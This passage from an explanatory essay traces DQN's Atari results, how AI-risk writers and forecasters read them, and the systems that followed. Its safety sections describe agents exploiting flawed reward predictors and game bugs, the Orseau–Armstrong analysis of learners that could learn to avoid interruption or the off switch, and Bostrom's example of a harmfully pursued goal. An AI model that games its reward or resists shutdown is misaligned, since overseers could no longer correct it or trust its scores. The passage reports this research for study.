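- **IMPALA** still scored above the human level on average, although it lost more than half its margin in 10 of the 15 games. The human level here is a professional's score on the original game, so the result does not mean that IMPALA beat people at the altered ones. Blüml and colleagues suggested several features of its training that might explain its lead, but did not test them separately.

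The human results also need some caution. Everyone played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice, so some of the improvement may come from experience with the game. The groups were small and the scores varied widely, with a 95% interval of about 1,400 to 15,300 for the altered Frostbite. But practice can't explain the size of the contrast, because the human players' practice had no effect on the agent, whose score was wiped out by the same change.

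Human learning also looks less impressive in this study than in Tsividis and colleagues' chart of best scores. Most people can grasp a game within minutes but need longer to play it well. The average participant scored below the professional baseline in all 15 original games, and reached less than a third of it in Frostbite.

### Did the agents fail to understand, or only to adapt?

Some of the drops can be explained without a shortcut. In Kangaroo, the mother kangaroo earns points for punching monkeys as well as for reaching her joey. Punching monkeys is a good way to score, but an agent that has learned to do it can use little of what it knows once the monkeys are removed. The same problem arises in Seaquest without enemies. These agents may have understood the original reward quite well, but they had never needed to learn the other ways of earning it.

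Besides shortcuts and missing skills, unfamiliar pictures could explain why DQN fails on altered games. DQN sees only shades of grey, so a new colour reaches it as a new brightness. It scored 144 in Breakout with all the bricks red, compared with 123 in the original game. Turning the paddle and ball red cut its score to 4, probably because the network no longer recognized the two most important objects. Lake and colleagues' prediction was therefore right for some changes of appearance and wrong for others. Pong is better evidence of a shortcut, because the ball looks and moves exactly as before and only the misleading clue has changed.

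DQN's defenders can fairly say that it never trained on altered games, and that DeepMind never claimed it would adapt to them without further training. Mnih and colleagues wrote that they evaluated their agents "on unmodified games", and they offered a learning procedure that people could run again on a new game. By that standard, the right test would let DQN practise on the altered game and measure how long it took to recover. Blüml and colleagues did not run that test.

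The *Nature* paper opens by saying that agents must "generalize past experience to new situations", which critics read as a promise. In context, the sentence describes the difficulty facing any agent in a complex world. Mnih and colleagues offered much more limited evidence for generalization. It came from their map of Space Invaders screens, and they did not test changes to the rules or graphics.

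The defence answers the charge that DeepMind overstated its experiment, but it is much weaker as a defence of the word "understand". The Pong agent had already learned in the original game to rely on the opponent when a person would watch the ball. The altered version exposed this mistake, which high scores on the original game could never have revealed because both methods earn the same points there.

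The experiment by Blüml and colleagues supports the claim that reward from one fixed version of a game is not enough to build agents that truly understand. They conclude more broadly that reward alone is not enough, which their experiment does not establish. If the opponent in Pong had sometimes stood still during training, the agent would have lost points by following the opponent's paddle and would have had a reason to follow the ball.

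## What did AI risk writers, forecasters and safety researchers take from the results?

Writers on AI risk took DQN as a sign that general AI might be closer than it had seemed, though few thought it was close. Forecasters used the growing record of Atari scores to test whether anyone could predict AI progress, with mixed results. Safety researchers probably got the most lasting use out of the games, because they could train agents to maximize a score and see what happened when the score didn't quite match what people wanted.

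### Excitement and alarm

Elon Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who both thought advanced AI could be dangerous, invested in DeepMind early, before the *Nature* paper came out. Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on the technology.

In September 2014, an online reading group was discussing *Superintelligence*, Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that far surpass human intelligence. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (KatjaGrace, 2014), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that Bostrom's section on AI was very short. He said he would have mentioned deep learning, or the Arcade Learning Environment as "a nice test for increasingly general intelligence algorithms".

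Paul Christiano, who later became a leading AI safety researcher, replied that one reason to avoid such topics is that forecasting from current experiments is hard. He was more interested in whether deep learning could "go all the way with relatively modest theoretical insight". He wrote that most people thought it probably could not, but that something like this had already happened in parts of machine learning and apparently in computer game-playing.

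The best-known reaction to DQN came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) quotes him on how the agent learned to play from only the screen and the score: "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed." The article also repeats the mistaken claim that this took "a matter of hours". The agent played each game for about 900 hours. A baby awake for ten hours a day would need three months to play one game that long, and more than twelve years to play all 49. Russell's comparison is better suited to how little DeepMind told the agent, and he was mostly right about that.

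Bostrom mentioned the Atari agent in a 2015 TED talk. According to Amara's transcript, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he said that the same system can learn to play any computer game on the Atari console. This was too strong, since DQN had scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge. But he immediately added that AI was "nowhere near" a human being's ability to learn and plan across different domains. His estimate of when human-level machine intelligence would arrive came from a survey of AI experts, whose median answer was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group.

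Christof Koch's essay in Scientific American was gloomier. He argued that people dominate the natural world because they are smarter than other animals, not faster or stronger, and that learning algorithms like DQN might therefore be "the dark clouds on humanity's horizon". Two months later, he was more cautious about timing in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, his review of Bostrom's book for the same magazine. He listed programs that teach themselves Atari games among the signs of a revolution, but wrote that such progress obscured how far away general AI was. He thought any prediction of its arrival was very uncertain because nobody knew quite what intelligence was.

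Koch also suggested that a narrow program built to maximize return on investments at any cost could set off a war and profit from it by hedging the right stocks. The danger comes from pursuing a number without regard to anything else, which DQN does in every game. It does not depend on general AI, so it hardly matters how many games one agent can play.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to reduce risks from powerful technology, wrote in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that a video of DeepMind's agent learning Breakout had astonished him in 2014.

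### Does success at Atari bring general AI closer?

None of these writers set out the argument step by step, but their remarks suggest something like this:

1. One learning method mastered dozens of different games.
2. Nobody gave it any knowledge of those games.
3. The scores then improved quickly.
4. With more computing power and a few new ideas, methods like it will extend from games to the tasks people do in the real world.
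5. General AI is therefore nearer than it seemed before.

"Mastered" is too strong for step 1. DQN reached 75% of the tester's score in 29 of the 49 games, and in only 19 when it started from positions that people had reached. Still, it did this with one fixed method, and no earlier method had come close. Step 1 is acceptable if "one method" is not taken to mean "one agent", because DeepMind trained a new network for every game.

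Step 2 holds up fairly well. The main reason to doubt it is that a deep network has many settings, such as the learning rate, the size of the replay memory and the number and size of the filters. A bad choice can ruin the training, and a paper that reports only the final values leaves out much of the search for them. A team could build a lot of knowledge about Atari into those values without writing any rules about bricks or ghosts. But DeepMind searched on only five games, and the agent passed the 75% mark on more than half of the rest, which tuning alone can't easily explain.

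Step 3 is true of the scores. DQN's median was 93.5% of the tester's level in 2015, and by the end of 2017 the best published median was 434%. But once an agent has passed a person at most games, a higher median mainly shows that it is getting better at what it could already do. It is a poor guide to how the agent would do on games outside the set or on altered versions of the same games, where much later agents still failed. Some of the gain came from using far more computing power.

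Most of the argument therefore depends on step 4, which the Atari scores could not support. The games come with a predefined score and an emulator that runs at up to a hundred times normal speed and never breaks. Another member of the reading group, SteveG, suggested that many real-world activities could be redefined as games with a score, but asked whether this would first require an accurate simulation of the real world. For most jobs no such simulation exists, and the right score is often hard to define.

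Russell doubted step 4 for a different reason. He estimated that a person takes about 20 trillion physical actions in a lifetime, and that flying to a conference to give a talk takes about 1.3 billion. Nobody could plan such a trip one movement at a time, so people plan in large chunks, such as booking a flight or taking a taxi, and fill in the details as they go. DQN had only joystick moves, and it gave almost no weight to anything half a minute away. Russell told Quanta Magazine that without a representation of "unlock the door", a machine could never really make progress on a game that requires it.

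Russell also thought there were only "two or three problems like that" and that if researchers solved all of them, it was not clear that any major obstacle to human-level AI would remain. By this reasoning, an agent that beat people at Montezuma's Revenge should have been a big step. But random network distillation and Agent57 got past the locked doors using novelty bonuses, longer horizons and billions of frames of play, without anyone giving them a set of high-level actions. Russell had therefore overestimated what the game required, and beating it was weaker evidence of progress on the general problem than he would have expected in 2015.

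It was reasonable to take notice of DQN and still think that general AI was probably far off. Suppose that in 2012 someone gave a 20% chance to the view that general AI needed only a few more ideas, and an 80% chance to the view that it needed many. Suppose also that a success like DQN's was 80% likely on the first view but still 50% likely on the second, because Atari games are simple and the emulator is fast. Seeing it happen should raise the first view from 20% to about 29%. These figures are only illustrative. The increase would be larger for anyone who, like Bellemare and colleagues, had thought that competence across Atari games would take new breakthroughs.

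Some researchers saw no cause for alarm. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, reported that Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Another leading researcher compared that fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier, a technology writer who worked at Microsoft Research, told the magazine that the dispute was really about religion, and that people were dramatizing their beliefs with a story about the end of days.

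The Mars comparison implies that general AI is too distant to worry about yet, which Bostrom half conceded when he said the field was nowhere near human abilities. It does not answer his other claim, that a very capable system with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous whenever it arrived. His example was an AI told to make people smile that puts electrodes in their faces because that is the most effective way. The Atari results provide little evidence about how soon such a system might exist, but they turned out to be much more useful for studying badly chosen goals.

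### Predicting the scores

By 2016 Atari was a good subject for forecasting, because dozens of papers had reported results on the same games and scored them relative to human play. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, plotted the best mean and median scores over time and extended the trends with both a straight line and an exponential curve. In May he predicted that the median would reach roughly 190% to 250% by the end of the year if progress was fairly predictable. In January 2017 he judged that this had been about right, because the medians in two new DeepMind papers were near the bottom and top of his range.

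That verdict depends on what counts as one agent. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) put the best median score of 2016 at about 150%, or about 250% for a system whose settings the researchers had tuned separately for each game. DeepMind's original claim was about one set of settings for every game. By that standard, the best result of 2016 was well below Brundage's forecast range.

For 2017 he attached a probability to each forecast, which makes them easier to check. These are the ones that bear on Atari or on learning across tasks:

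| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best median between 300% and 500% | 80% | True (434%) |
| Best median between 400% and 500% | 60% | True |
| Best mean between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | True |
| An agent scores over 120% at Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False |
| An agent matches A3C, a 2016 DeepMind agent, with 5% of its data | 70% | True |
| A really impressive result in transfer learning | 70% | False |

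Transfer learning, which DQN did not do, means using what a system learned on one task to help with another. Brundage asked a specialist, Sebastian Ruder, whether anything that year had met the standard. Ruder agreed that there had been significant progress but thought experts would struggle to agree on one achievement, so Brundage marked the forecast as false. He admitted relying too much on how fashionable the subject was.

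Brundage's forecast for Montezuma's Revenge failed. He later noticed that one run of the agent that Bellemare and colleagues built in 2016 had already passed 120%, but he did not count it because other runs had not. Researchers reached that mark reliably in 2018, less than a year after his deadline. Extrapolating the trend worked well for a median over dozens of games, where many small improvements add up, but not for a single game where progress depended on somebody finding a better way of exploring.

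Marc Bellemare, who helped Brundage settle the Atari forecasts, cautioned that the 434% came from Ape-X, a DeepMind system that used far more computing power and far more play than earlier agents. He thought comparing it with them mostly measured the resources available to researchers. With resources comparable to those of the 2016 papers, the best median Brundage knew of was 223%, from Rainbow, an agent that combined several improvements to DQN. Bellemare judged that, with comparable compute, the three forecasts about the mean and median would all have failed.

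The caveat changes the verdict on Brundage's forecasting. A Brier score measures how good a set of probabilities was:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brundage scored 0.22 across all his 2017 forecasts, slightly better than chance. That score seems to include a forecast about transfer learning that he had decided to leave out, and without it he scored 0.21. His five Atari forecasts score 0.19 on their own, but 0.39, much worse than chance, if the three that Bellemare questioned count as false.

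Each way of scoring is fair for a different purpose. Ape-X should count in forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, because someone did pay for its extra computing power, but not in measures of how quickly learning methods are improving. The "fast gains" in the risk argument above could refer to either kind of progress.

### What researchers expected in 2016

A much larger set of forecasts came from a survey in May and June 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 of them replied. The survey asked about 32 milestones, with each respondent seeing a random selection. Several of them concerned games:

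| Milestone | Median forecast | Date implied | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 3 years | 2019 | 39 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 6.6 years | Early 2023 | 33 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 years | Early 2025 | 38 |
| Play a random computer game as well as a novice after less than 10 minutes | 12.4 years | Late 2028 | 44 |
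| Beat the best Go players after no more games than they have played | 17.6 years | Early 2034 | 42 |

The two Atari questions allowed the system no game-specific knowledge, while the question about a random computer game let it train on other games first. That question comes closest to describing a general agent, one that applies what it has learned to a game it has never seen. Respondents expected this ability nearly four years later than professional-level play on every Atari game. As a group, they distinguished general ability from high scores achieved with a general method.

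The Atari milestone arrived early. DeepMind announced Agent57 at the end of March 2020, less than four years after the survey. Katja Grace, who had led the survey, asked the next day whether this settled the question. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, went through the conditions:

- **Professional testers.** DeepMind's human baseline came from a professional tester for at least 49 of the games. Grace doubted that the testers were top players, since they had only two hours of practice and a quick search turned up higher scores online. But the survey had asked about testers, not champions.
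- **No game-specific knowledge.** As far as she could tell, Agent57 had none.
- **All Atari games.** Agent57 played 57 of several hundred. But Bellemare and colleagues had picked 50 of those at random, so Grace thought an agent that could play them all could probably learn the others without much extra work.

The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, so the milestone could be feasible even if agents had succeeded only on the 57 games and not on every Atari game. Grace concluded that it was more likely than not already feasible.

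The median respondent had put a 10% chance on this happening by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026, so it was a considerable surprise when it happened before 2021. (The table gives 8.8 years rather than ten because its figure comes from fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves.) However, only 19 people had answered the version of the question that produced the 2021 date. The two versions also gave different results for later years. People who gave a date for each probability reached a 90% chance after 15 years, while people who gave a probability for each date reached only 60% after 20.

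The wording also helped Agent57, because it put no limit on practice or computing power. An agent could satisfy it even after playing Skiing for 41 years. The question about 20 minutes of play, by contrast, tested whether machines learn as quickly as people. Atari 100K does not answer that question, because it allows more than five times as much play and compares agents with DeepMind's tester instead of novices.

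Other forecasts about games did worse. According to a later version of *Atari early*, no program had matched the best Angry Birds players by the forecast date, although the organizers of an Angry Birds contest cited the survey as a reason to try harder. A system beat elite professionals at six-player Texas hold'em in 2019, in time for the poker forecast, but Grace was not sure this meant it could win the World Series of Poker.

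Patrick Levermore checked all 32 milestones in early 2023 and counted ten that had happened, while the experts had expected about nine (*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore, 2023). The experts' Brier score was 0.19, or 0.21 after he changed his mind about two of the milestones. Randomly reassigning their dates among the milestones would have given a worse score, 0.31, so they had some idea of which abilities would come first.

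Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than forecast at writing text and code, and more slowly than forecast at games and robotics. Atari was therefore an exception among games. Games had the most visible results in 2016, but anyone who used them to predict progress in the rest of AI would have missed that writing text and code was about to advance fastest.

### The score as a goal

The Atari agents also gave safety researchers a simple case of the old problem of making a machine pursue what people want. Russell told Quanta Magazine that it would be fairly easy to prove that DQN could never change its goal of raising the score. A harder case is wire-heading, in which the agent tampers with whatever produces the score. DQN could not do this because it could only move a joystick, but a machine that acted in the real world might be able to reach the console.

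Russell thought machines should learn their goals by watching people, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The machine works out from people's behaviour what reward they are pursuing, whereas an ordinary agent is given a reward and works out how to behave. For example, a household robot that watches someone get up, grind beans in a noisy machine and look happier afterwards should conclude that coffee is valuable in the morning.

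In 2015 these were ideas for future research. Over the next three years, researchers tested several related ideas, mostly on Atari games or on the learning rule behind DQN.

### Interrupting a learning agent

People will sometimes need to stop a machine that is about to do damage. If the machine learns from reward, interruptions may teach it something unintended, such as avoiding the places where people interrupt it or disabling the off switch. In 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute analysed when this happens. One of their main results concerns Q-learning, though the work is mathematical and includes no Atari experiment.

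They imagined a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or do the more valuable job of carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person has to stop the robot outside and bring it in. Suppose sorting boxes is worth 1, an uninterrupted trip outside is worth 1.8, and the person interrupts half of all trips, which then earn nothing.

A learner called Sarsa updates each value using the action that actually came next. It values stepping outside at 0.9, the average of 1.8 and 0, and so learns to stay in the warehouse. Q-learning uses the best available action instead. Once the robot is outside, the best action is still to carry boxes, so stepping outside keeps its value of 1.8 however often the person interrupts. DQN updates its values the same way, which lets it learn from old memories and also stops interruptions from distorting those values.

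Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, provided that the interruptions leave it enough chances to keep trying every action. Sarsa is not, but they showed how to modify it so that it is. The result has important limits:

- The proof covers learning in an environment with a finite number of situations, where the estimates are certain to converge. A deep Q-network has no such guarantee, so the distortion could return through errors in the network.
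- The interruption has to look to the agent like a change in its own action, not like something the world did to it. DQN's training on Atari shows why this matters. Because DeepMind treated a lost life as the end of the game, the agent learned to avoid losing lives. If pressing the off switch also counted as the end of the game, Q-learning would learn to avoid it too.
- The property makes an agent indifferent to interruptions. It gives the agent no reason to help anyone who wants to stop it.

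### Learning the goal from comparisons

In 2017 Paul Christiano, by then at OpenAI, worked with colleagues there and at DeepMind, including Shane Legg, to train agents without giving them a score. They showed a person pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. A second network learned to predict a reward for each moment of play that would explain the person's choices:

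P(clip 1 is preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the network predicts for the two clips. If it predicts 2 for the first and 1 for the second, the person should choose the first with a probability of about 73%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to better match the person's actual choices. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent plays the game to earn as much predicted reward as possible, and the person compares its newest clips.

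They tested this on the seven games from DeepMind's 2013 paper, after blacking out the on-screen score so that the agent could not read it. People compared about 5,500 pairs of clips per game, which took a few hours. For comparison, the researchers also ran versions in which a program chose the clip with the higher real score.

With the program as judge, the agents did as well or nearly as well at Beam Rider and Pong as agents trained in the ordinary way on the game score. They learned more slowly at Seaquest and Q*bert, and never caught up at Breakout and Space Invaders. Agents with human judges usually did about as well as those judged by the program, or slightly worse. At Q*bert the agent with human judges could not get past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

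In Enduro, a driving game, training on human judgments worked better than training on the real score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns any points. The judges tended to prefer any clip in which the agent made progress toward overtaking, which gave it a series of small rewards.

In one Pong experiment, the researchers collected all the comparisons early, from clips of untrained play, instead of continuing to ask for them during training. The predictor captured only part of the goal, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It kept up extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of shots.

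### Rewards that agents exploited

Borja Ibarz and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI studied this kind of failure more closely in 2018. They trained a DQN-style agent on nine games, again without the score, using both comparisons and recordings of expert play. It beat plain imitation of the experts in seven games and was better than humans in two, Pong and Enduro.

Then they took reward predictors from finished experiments, froze them, and trained new agents against them. A frozen predictor cannot learn from new comparisons, so its errors remain when an agent finds them. In some games the predicted reward climbed while the real score stayed low. An agent playing Montezuma's Revenge kept approaching the key without picking it up, one playing H.E.R.O. repeatedly fired at a spider and just missed, and one playing Private Eye kept looking left and right.

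Each agent had found behaviour that resembled success closely enough to get a high reward from the predictor. This is a very small version of the problem in Bostrom's electrode example, and here the score reveals it. Ibarz and colleagues found that continuing to ask people for comparisons during training largely fixed the problem, because people could mark down the new behaviour as soon as it appeared. But this requires people to recognise the mistake in a clip a second or two long. That is easy when a player is pacing in front of a key, but may be much harder when people do not understand the task well themselves.

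A game's own score can also be a flawed goal. In 2018 Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg trained networks like DeepMind's to play Atari games, using an evolutionary method that makes random changes to the weights and keeps the better results. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, one agent finished the first level and then jumped from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the next level, but the cubes began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million before time ran out, compared with about 13,000 for DeepMind's human tester.

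Another of their agents lured an enemy into following it off the edge of the pyramid. It lost a life each time, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could repeat the trick indefinitely.

The blinking cubes were almost certainly a bug, and the agent could not trigger it reliably. The same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test games. Still, the learning worked as it should, because the researchers had rewarded the agent for points and it found the game's richest source of them.

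DQN found its Breakout tunnel through the same kind of search. In 2014, Scientific American quoted Hassabis saying that the algorithm "ruthlessly exploits the weakness in the system that it has found". The audience applauded the tunnel, which exploited a weakness that was part of the game. The weakness in Q*bert was a programming error, but an agent could not distinguish the two from the score.

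## Did later general AI systems grow out of this approach?

Later general AI systems grew out of this approach only in part. After DQN, agents that learn from reward with little built-in knowledge of the task succeeded at many more kinds of task, and a stronger version of DeepMind's 2015 claim was made for one of them, DreamerV3. But today's most general systems, large language models, became general by learning to predict human text. Reinforcement learning was later used to improve models that had already learned a great deal from text.

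### Planning with a learned model

DQN picks the action with the highest estimated value and never works out what might happen next. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, described MuZero, a DeepMind agent that does look ahead. AlphaZero, its predecessor, needed the rules of a board game to do this. MuZero learns to predict the consequences of its moves, using three connected networks:

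- The representation network turns the last 32 screens and actions into an internal summary.
- The dynamics network takes a summary and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next summary.
- The prediction network takes a summary and estimates the future reward and the most promising actions.

Before each Atari decision, MuZero uses its neural networks to run 50 short simulations. The networks predict only what matters for planning, not the full next screen.

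MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without being given the rules. It also beat the human baseline on 51 of 57 Atari games, with a median human-normalized score of 2,041%. But it trained on 20 billion frames for each game, a hundred times as many as DQN, and still scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also replaced MuZero's training rule with Q-learning and removed the search. This version learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Search during play mattered less in Atari games than in Go, and the trained network played well even with a single simulation per decision. Most of the benefit of search therefore seems to come from better training targets.

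### An agent that can take on new goals

MuZero was a single method, but it was still trained separately for each game. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained one DeepMind agent to play games it had never seen. They built XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the terrain, the objects and the players' goals. A goal combines simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in which its goal is met.

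The XLand agent receives its goal as part of its input, so people can give it a new goal without retraining it. This removes one of the limits that Lake and colleagues found in DQN, whose Q-values are tied to a single goal.

After training on 700,000 games, the agent could play Capture the Flag and hide and seek, which were not among them. It earned some reward in every test level that a person could solve, though that is a low bar. Stooke and colleagues described its behaviour as generally useful rather than optimal, since it often experimented until it recognized that it had reached its goal. About half an hour of extra training on a new game raised its score dramatically, while an agent that started from scratch often failed completely.

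Training the XLand agent took more than ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of games. The researchers had to keep changing the games to suit the agent's current ability, and each new generation of agents started by learning from the previous one. The agent's generality is also limited to XLand, where every game has the same controls and physics, and the movable objects come in four shapes and three colours.

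### One configuration for 150 tasks

DreamerV3 is the closest successor to the general agent claimed in the *Nature* paper on DQN. DQN's 49 tasks all came from one console, while Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, 3D mazes, simulated robots and Minecraft (*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, *Nature*, 2025). They kept the same hyperparameters throughout, except for practical settings such as how heavily training reused stored experience.

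DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that compresses each input into a short code and predicts the next code and reward. The agent then practises on 16-step sequences that the model generates. An actor network chooses the actions, and a critic network estimates the reward that will follow. DreamerV3 still has a replay memory, and it keeps its critic stable with a slowly changing copy, much as DQN used a target network.

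It also handles two of DQN's weaknesses better:

- **Reward size.** DQN clipped every reward to 1 or −1. DreamerV3 keeps the real rewards, but predicts them as probabilities spread over a range of exponentially spaced values. The size of a correction then does not depend on the size of the reward, so the same settings work for games with very different scores.
- **Distant rewards.** DreamerV3's discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 450 decisions away still counts as about 26% of an immediate one, compared with 1% for DQN.

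DreamerV3 trained on 200 million frames per Atari game, the same as DQN, and outscored MuZero with a fraction of the computing power. Its most noticed result was in Minecraft, where a player has to obtain 12 items in order, from wood to a diamond, in a new random world each time. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond. All ten DreamerV3 agents found one within 100 million steps, each on a single graphics processor and without human examples. An earlier system had used recordings of human play and 720 graphics processors for nine days.

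However, *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 only occasionally finds a diamond. Hafner and colleagues also made the game a little easier by speeding up block breaking, because an agent that picks its actions partly at random would almost never hold a button down for hundreds of steps in a row.

In another experiment, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the rewards or the task of reconstructing DreamerV3's inputs from shaping the world model's codes. Reconstruction mattered much more. DreamerV3 learns how to interpret the screen mostly by predicting what it sees, whereas DQN learned this entirely from the score. DreamerV3 is strong evidence that one method can learn very different tasks, but it is not a general agent, because it still needs a new network for each task. Hafner and colleagues list a single world model for many domains as future work.

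### Gato: one network that learned by imitation

For Gato, another DeepMind system, Reed, Żołna and colleagues instead trained one network of 1.2 billion weights on 604 tasks (*A Generalist Agent*, 2022). The same weights can play Atari games, describe photographs, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm.

Gato's researchers turned everything into a sequence of tokens, the small units that language models process. A token can be a piece of a word, a patch of an image, a button press or a movement of a robot's joint. Gato learned to predict the next word or action in recorded examples, and received no rewards during training. To show it which task to perform, the researchers usually began with part of a successful demonstration.

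Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games and more than doubled it in 11. On over 450 of the 604 tasks, it scored at least 50% on a scale where random play is 0% and the expert it learned from is 100%.

Gato's training text came from people, but its Atari examples came from reinforcement learning agents that had each trained on one game. Those agents had to learn the skills before Gato could copy them. Gato therefore learned Atari in much the same way as the student networks of 2015. Two of the researchers behind those networks, Emilio Parisotto and Sergio Gómez Colmenarejo, also worked on Gato.

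Learning by copying other agents also limited what Gato could achieve. Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size on 51 Atari games alone, and it beat the average human at 44. In the other seven, the agents it copied had also scored below the average human.

Training on many tasks did not always help Gato learn a new one. Reed and colleagues kept Boxing out of the training data, then trained smaller versions of Gato on a few examples of it. A network that started from random weights seemed to do better than any trained on other tasks first, possibly because Boxing looks so different from them. Earlier training did help with a robot arm. Gato's earlier training only included the arm stacking red blocks on blue ones, but after 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on those demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

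### Language models and the return of reward

Language models took imitation much further. To predict the next word across a vast amount of text, a model has to learn something about the many subjects people write about, including how people solve problems and explain their goals. It could not have learned this much from a game score. One model could then write poetry, answer physics questions and summarize legal documents, and people could give it a new task just by describing it.

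Reinforcement learning returned in two forms, and the earlier one came almost directly from Atari research. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained Atari agents on a reward learned from people's comparisons of video clips. Developers later used the same idea to train chatbots, with people comparing answers instead of clips.

The other form became prominent in 2024 and 2025 with models trained to reason. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-known example. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work. It then generated about 100 million more using a program that checks every step. Developers train coding agents similarly, by running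 the code the agents write.

These methods work partly because the model has already learned from human text, which mostly solved the exploration problem that had stopped DQN. If a correct answer were one particular sequence of 100 tokens, and a program chose each token at random from Gato's vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, its chance of success would be about 1 in 10^450, far worse than any odds DQN faced in Montezuma's Revenge. A trained language model might solve the same problem once in ten attempts, which gives reinforcement learning plenty of successes to build on.

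The rewards also differ from a game score:

| Reward | What produces it | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | The game | Often many times a minute | The score may not match what people want |
| Human preference | People, or a network that predicts their judgments | After a whole answer | It favours answers that look good to the judges |
| Checked result | A proof checker, a software test or a known answer | Usually at the end of an attempt | Many tasks have no reliable check |

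A Breakout agent plays one fixed game and is rewarded for every brick, while a reasoning model is scored once on each of a huge variety of problems. The model therefore has much less to gain from a trick that works on only one problem, but it can still learn to exploit a faulty check, as the Q*bert agent exploited the blinking cubes.

Some researchers have also returned to training models on games. *Play to Generalize* (2025) describes training a model on Snake and an object-rotation puzzle, then testing whether its skills carried over to seven Atari games.

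### How well do general models play Atari?

General models can play a game without training on it if someone explains the rules, which DQN could not do. But they play badly. *AtariBench* tested nine of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 games. Each model played each game ten times for 30 seconds, and the game paused while the model computed its response.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the models, and random play came near the bottom. But in 30 seconds of Breakout, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 4.5 points. It could see a few recent moments of its own play, but it did not learn from its mistakes as DQN did over millions of decisions. Agents that had each trained on a single game did far better, with an average rank of 1.19 in the games that included them.

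The researchers also asked multiple-choice questions about moments in ten of the games, to find out where the models went wrong:

| Model | Seeing objects | Judging motion | Choosing the next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning effort | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 91% | 73% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 65% | 72% | 67% |

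Motion was the most common source of trouble. In one Breakout turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the ball as moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left, then moved the paddle right five times. More thinking did not reliably help, because a model that misreads the screen can reason carefully to the wrong move. The record of earlier play could also mislead the models. Researchers took 28 moments at which a model had misjudged where things were and asked again. It made such errors in 11 of them with the full history and in three with only the current screen.

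The newest models can probably do better than these results suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers used as a judge rather than a player, answered 93% of the same questions correctly, compared with 86% for the best player. Half a minute is also too short to show whether a model could improve with practice. But the models had help, because the researchers wrote out the rules and chose games that people can grasp quickly. According to *AtariBench*, most models made little progress in VideoGameBench, a 2025 test on more complex commercial games.

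### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who worked on DQN, AlphaZero and MuZero, thinks the field should now rely much more on agents learning from their own experience, as DQN did. He made this argument with Richard Sutton, who had called DQN's method "a big deal" in 2015. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) divides recent AI history into an era of simulation, which includes Atari, an era of human data, and an era of experience that is just beginning.

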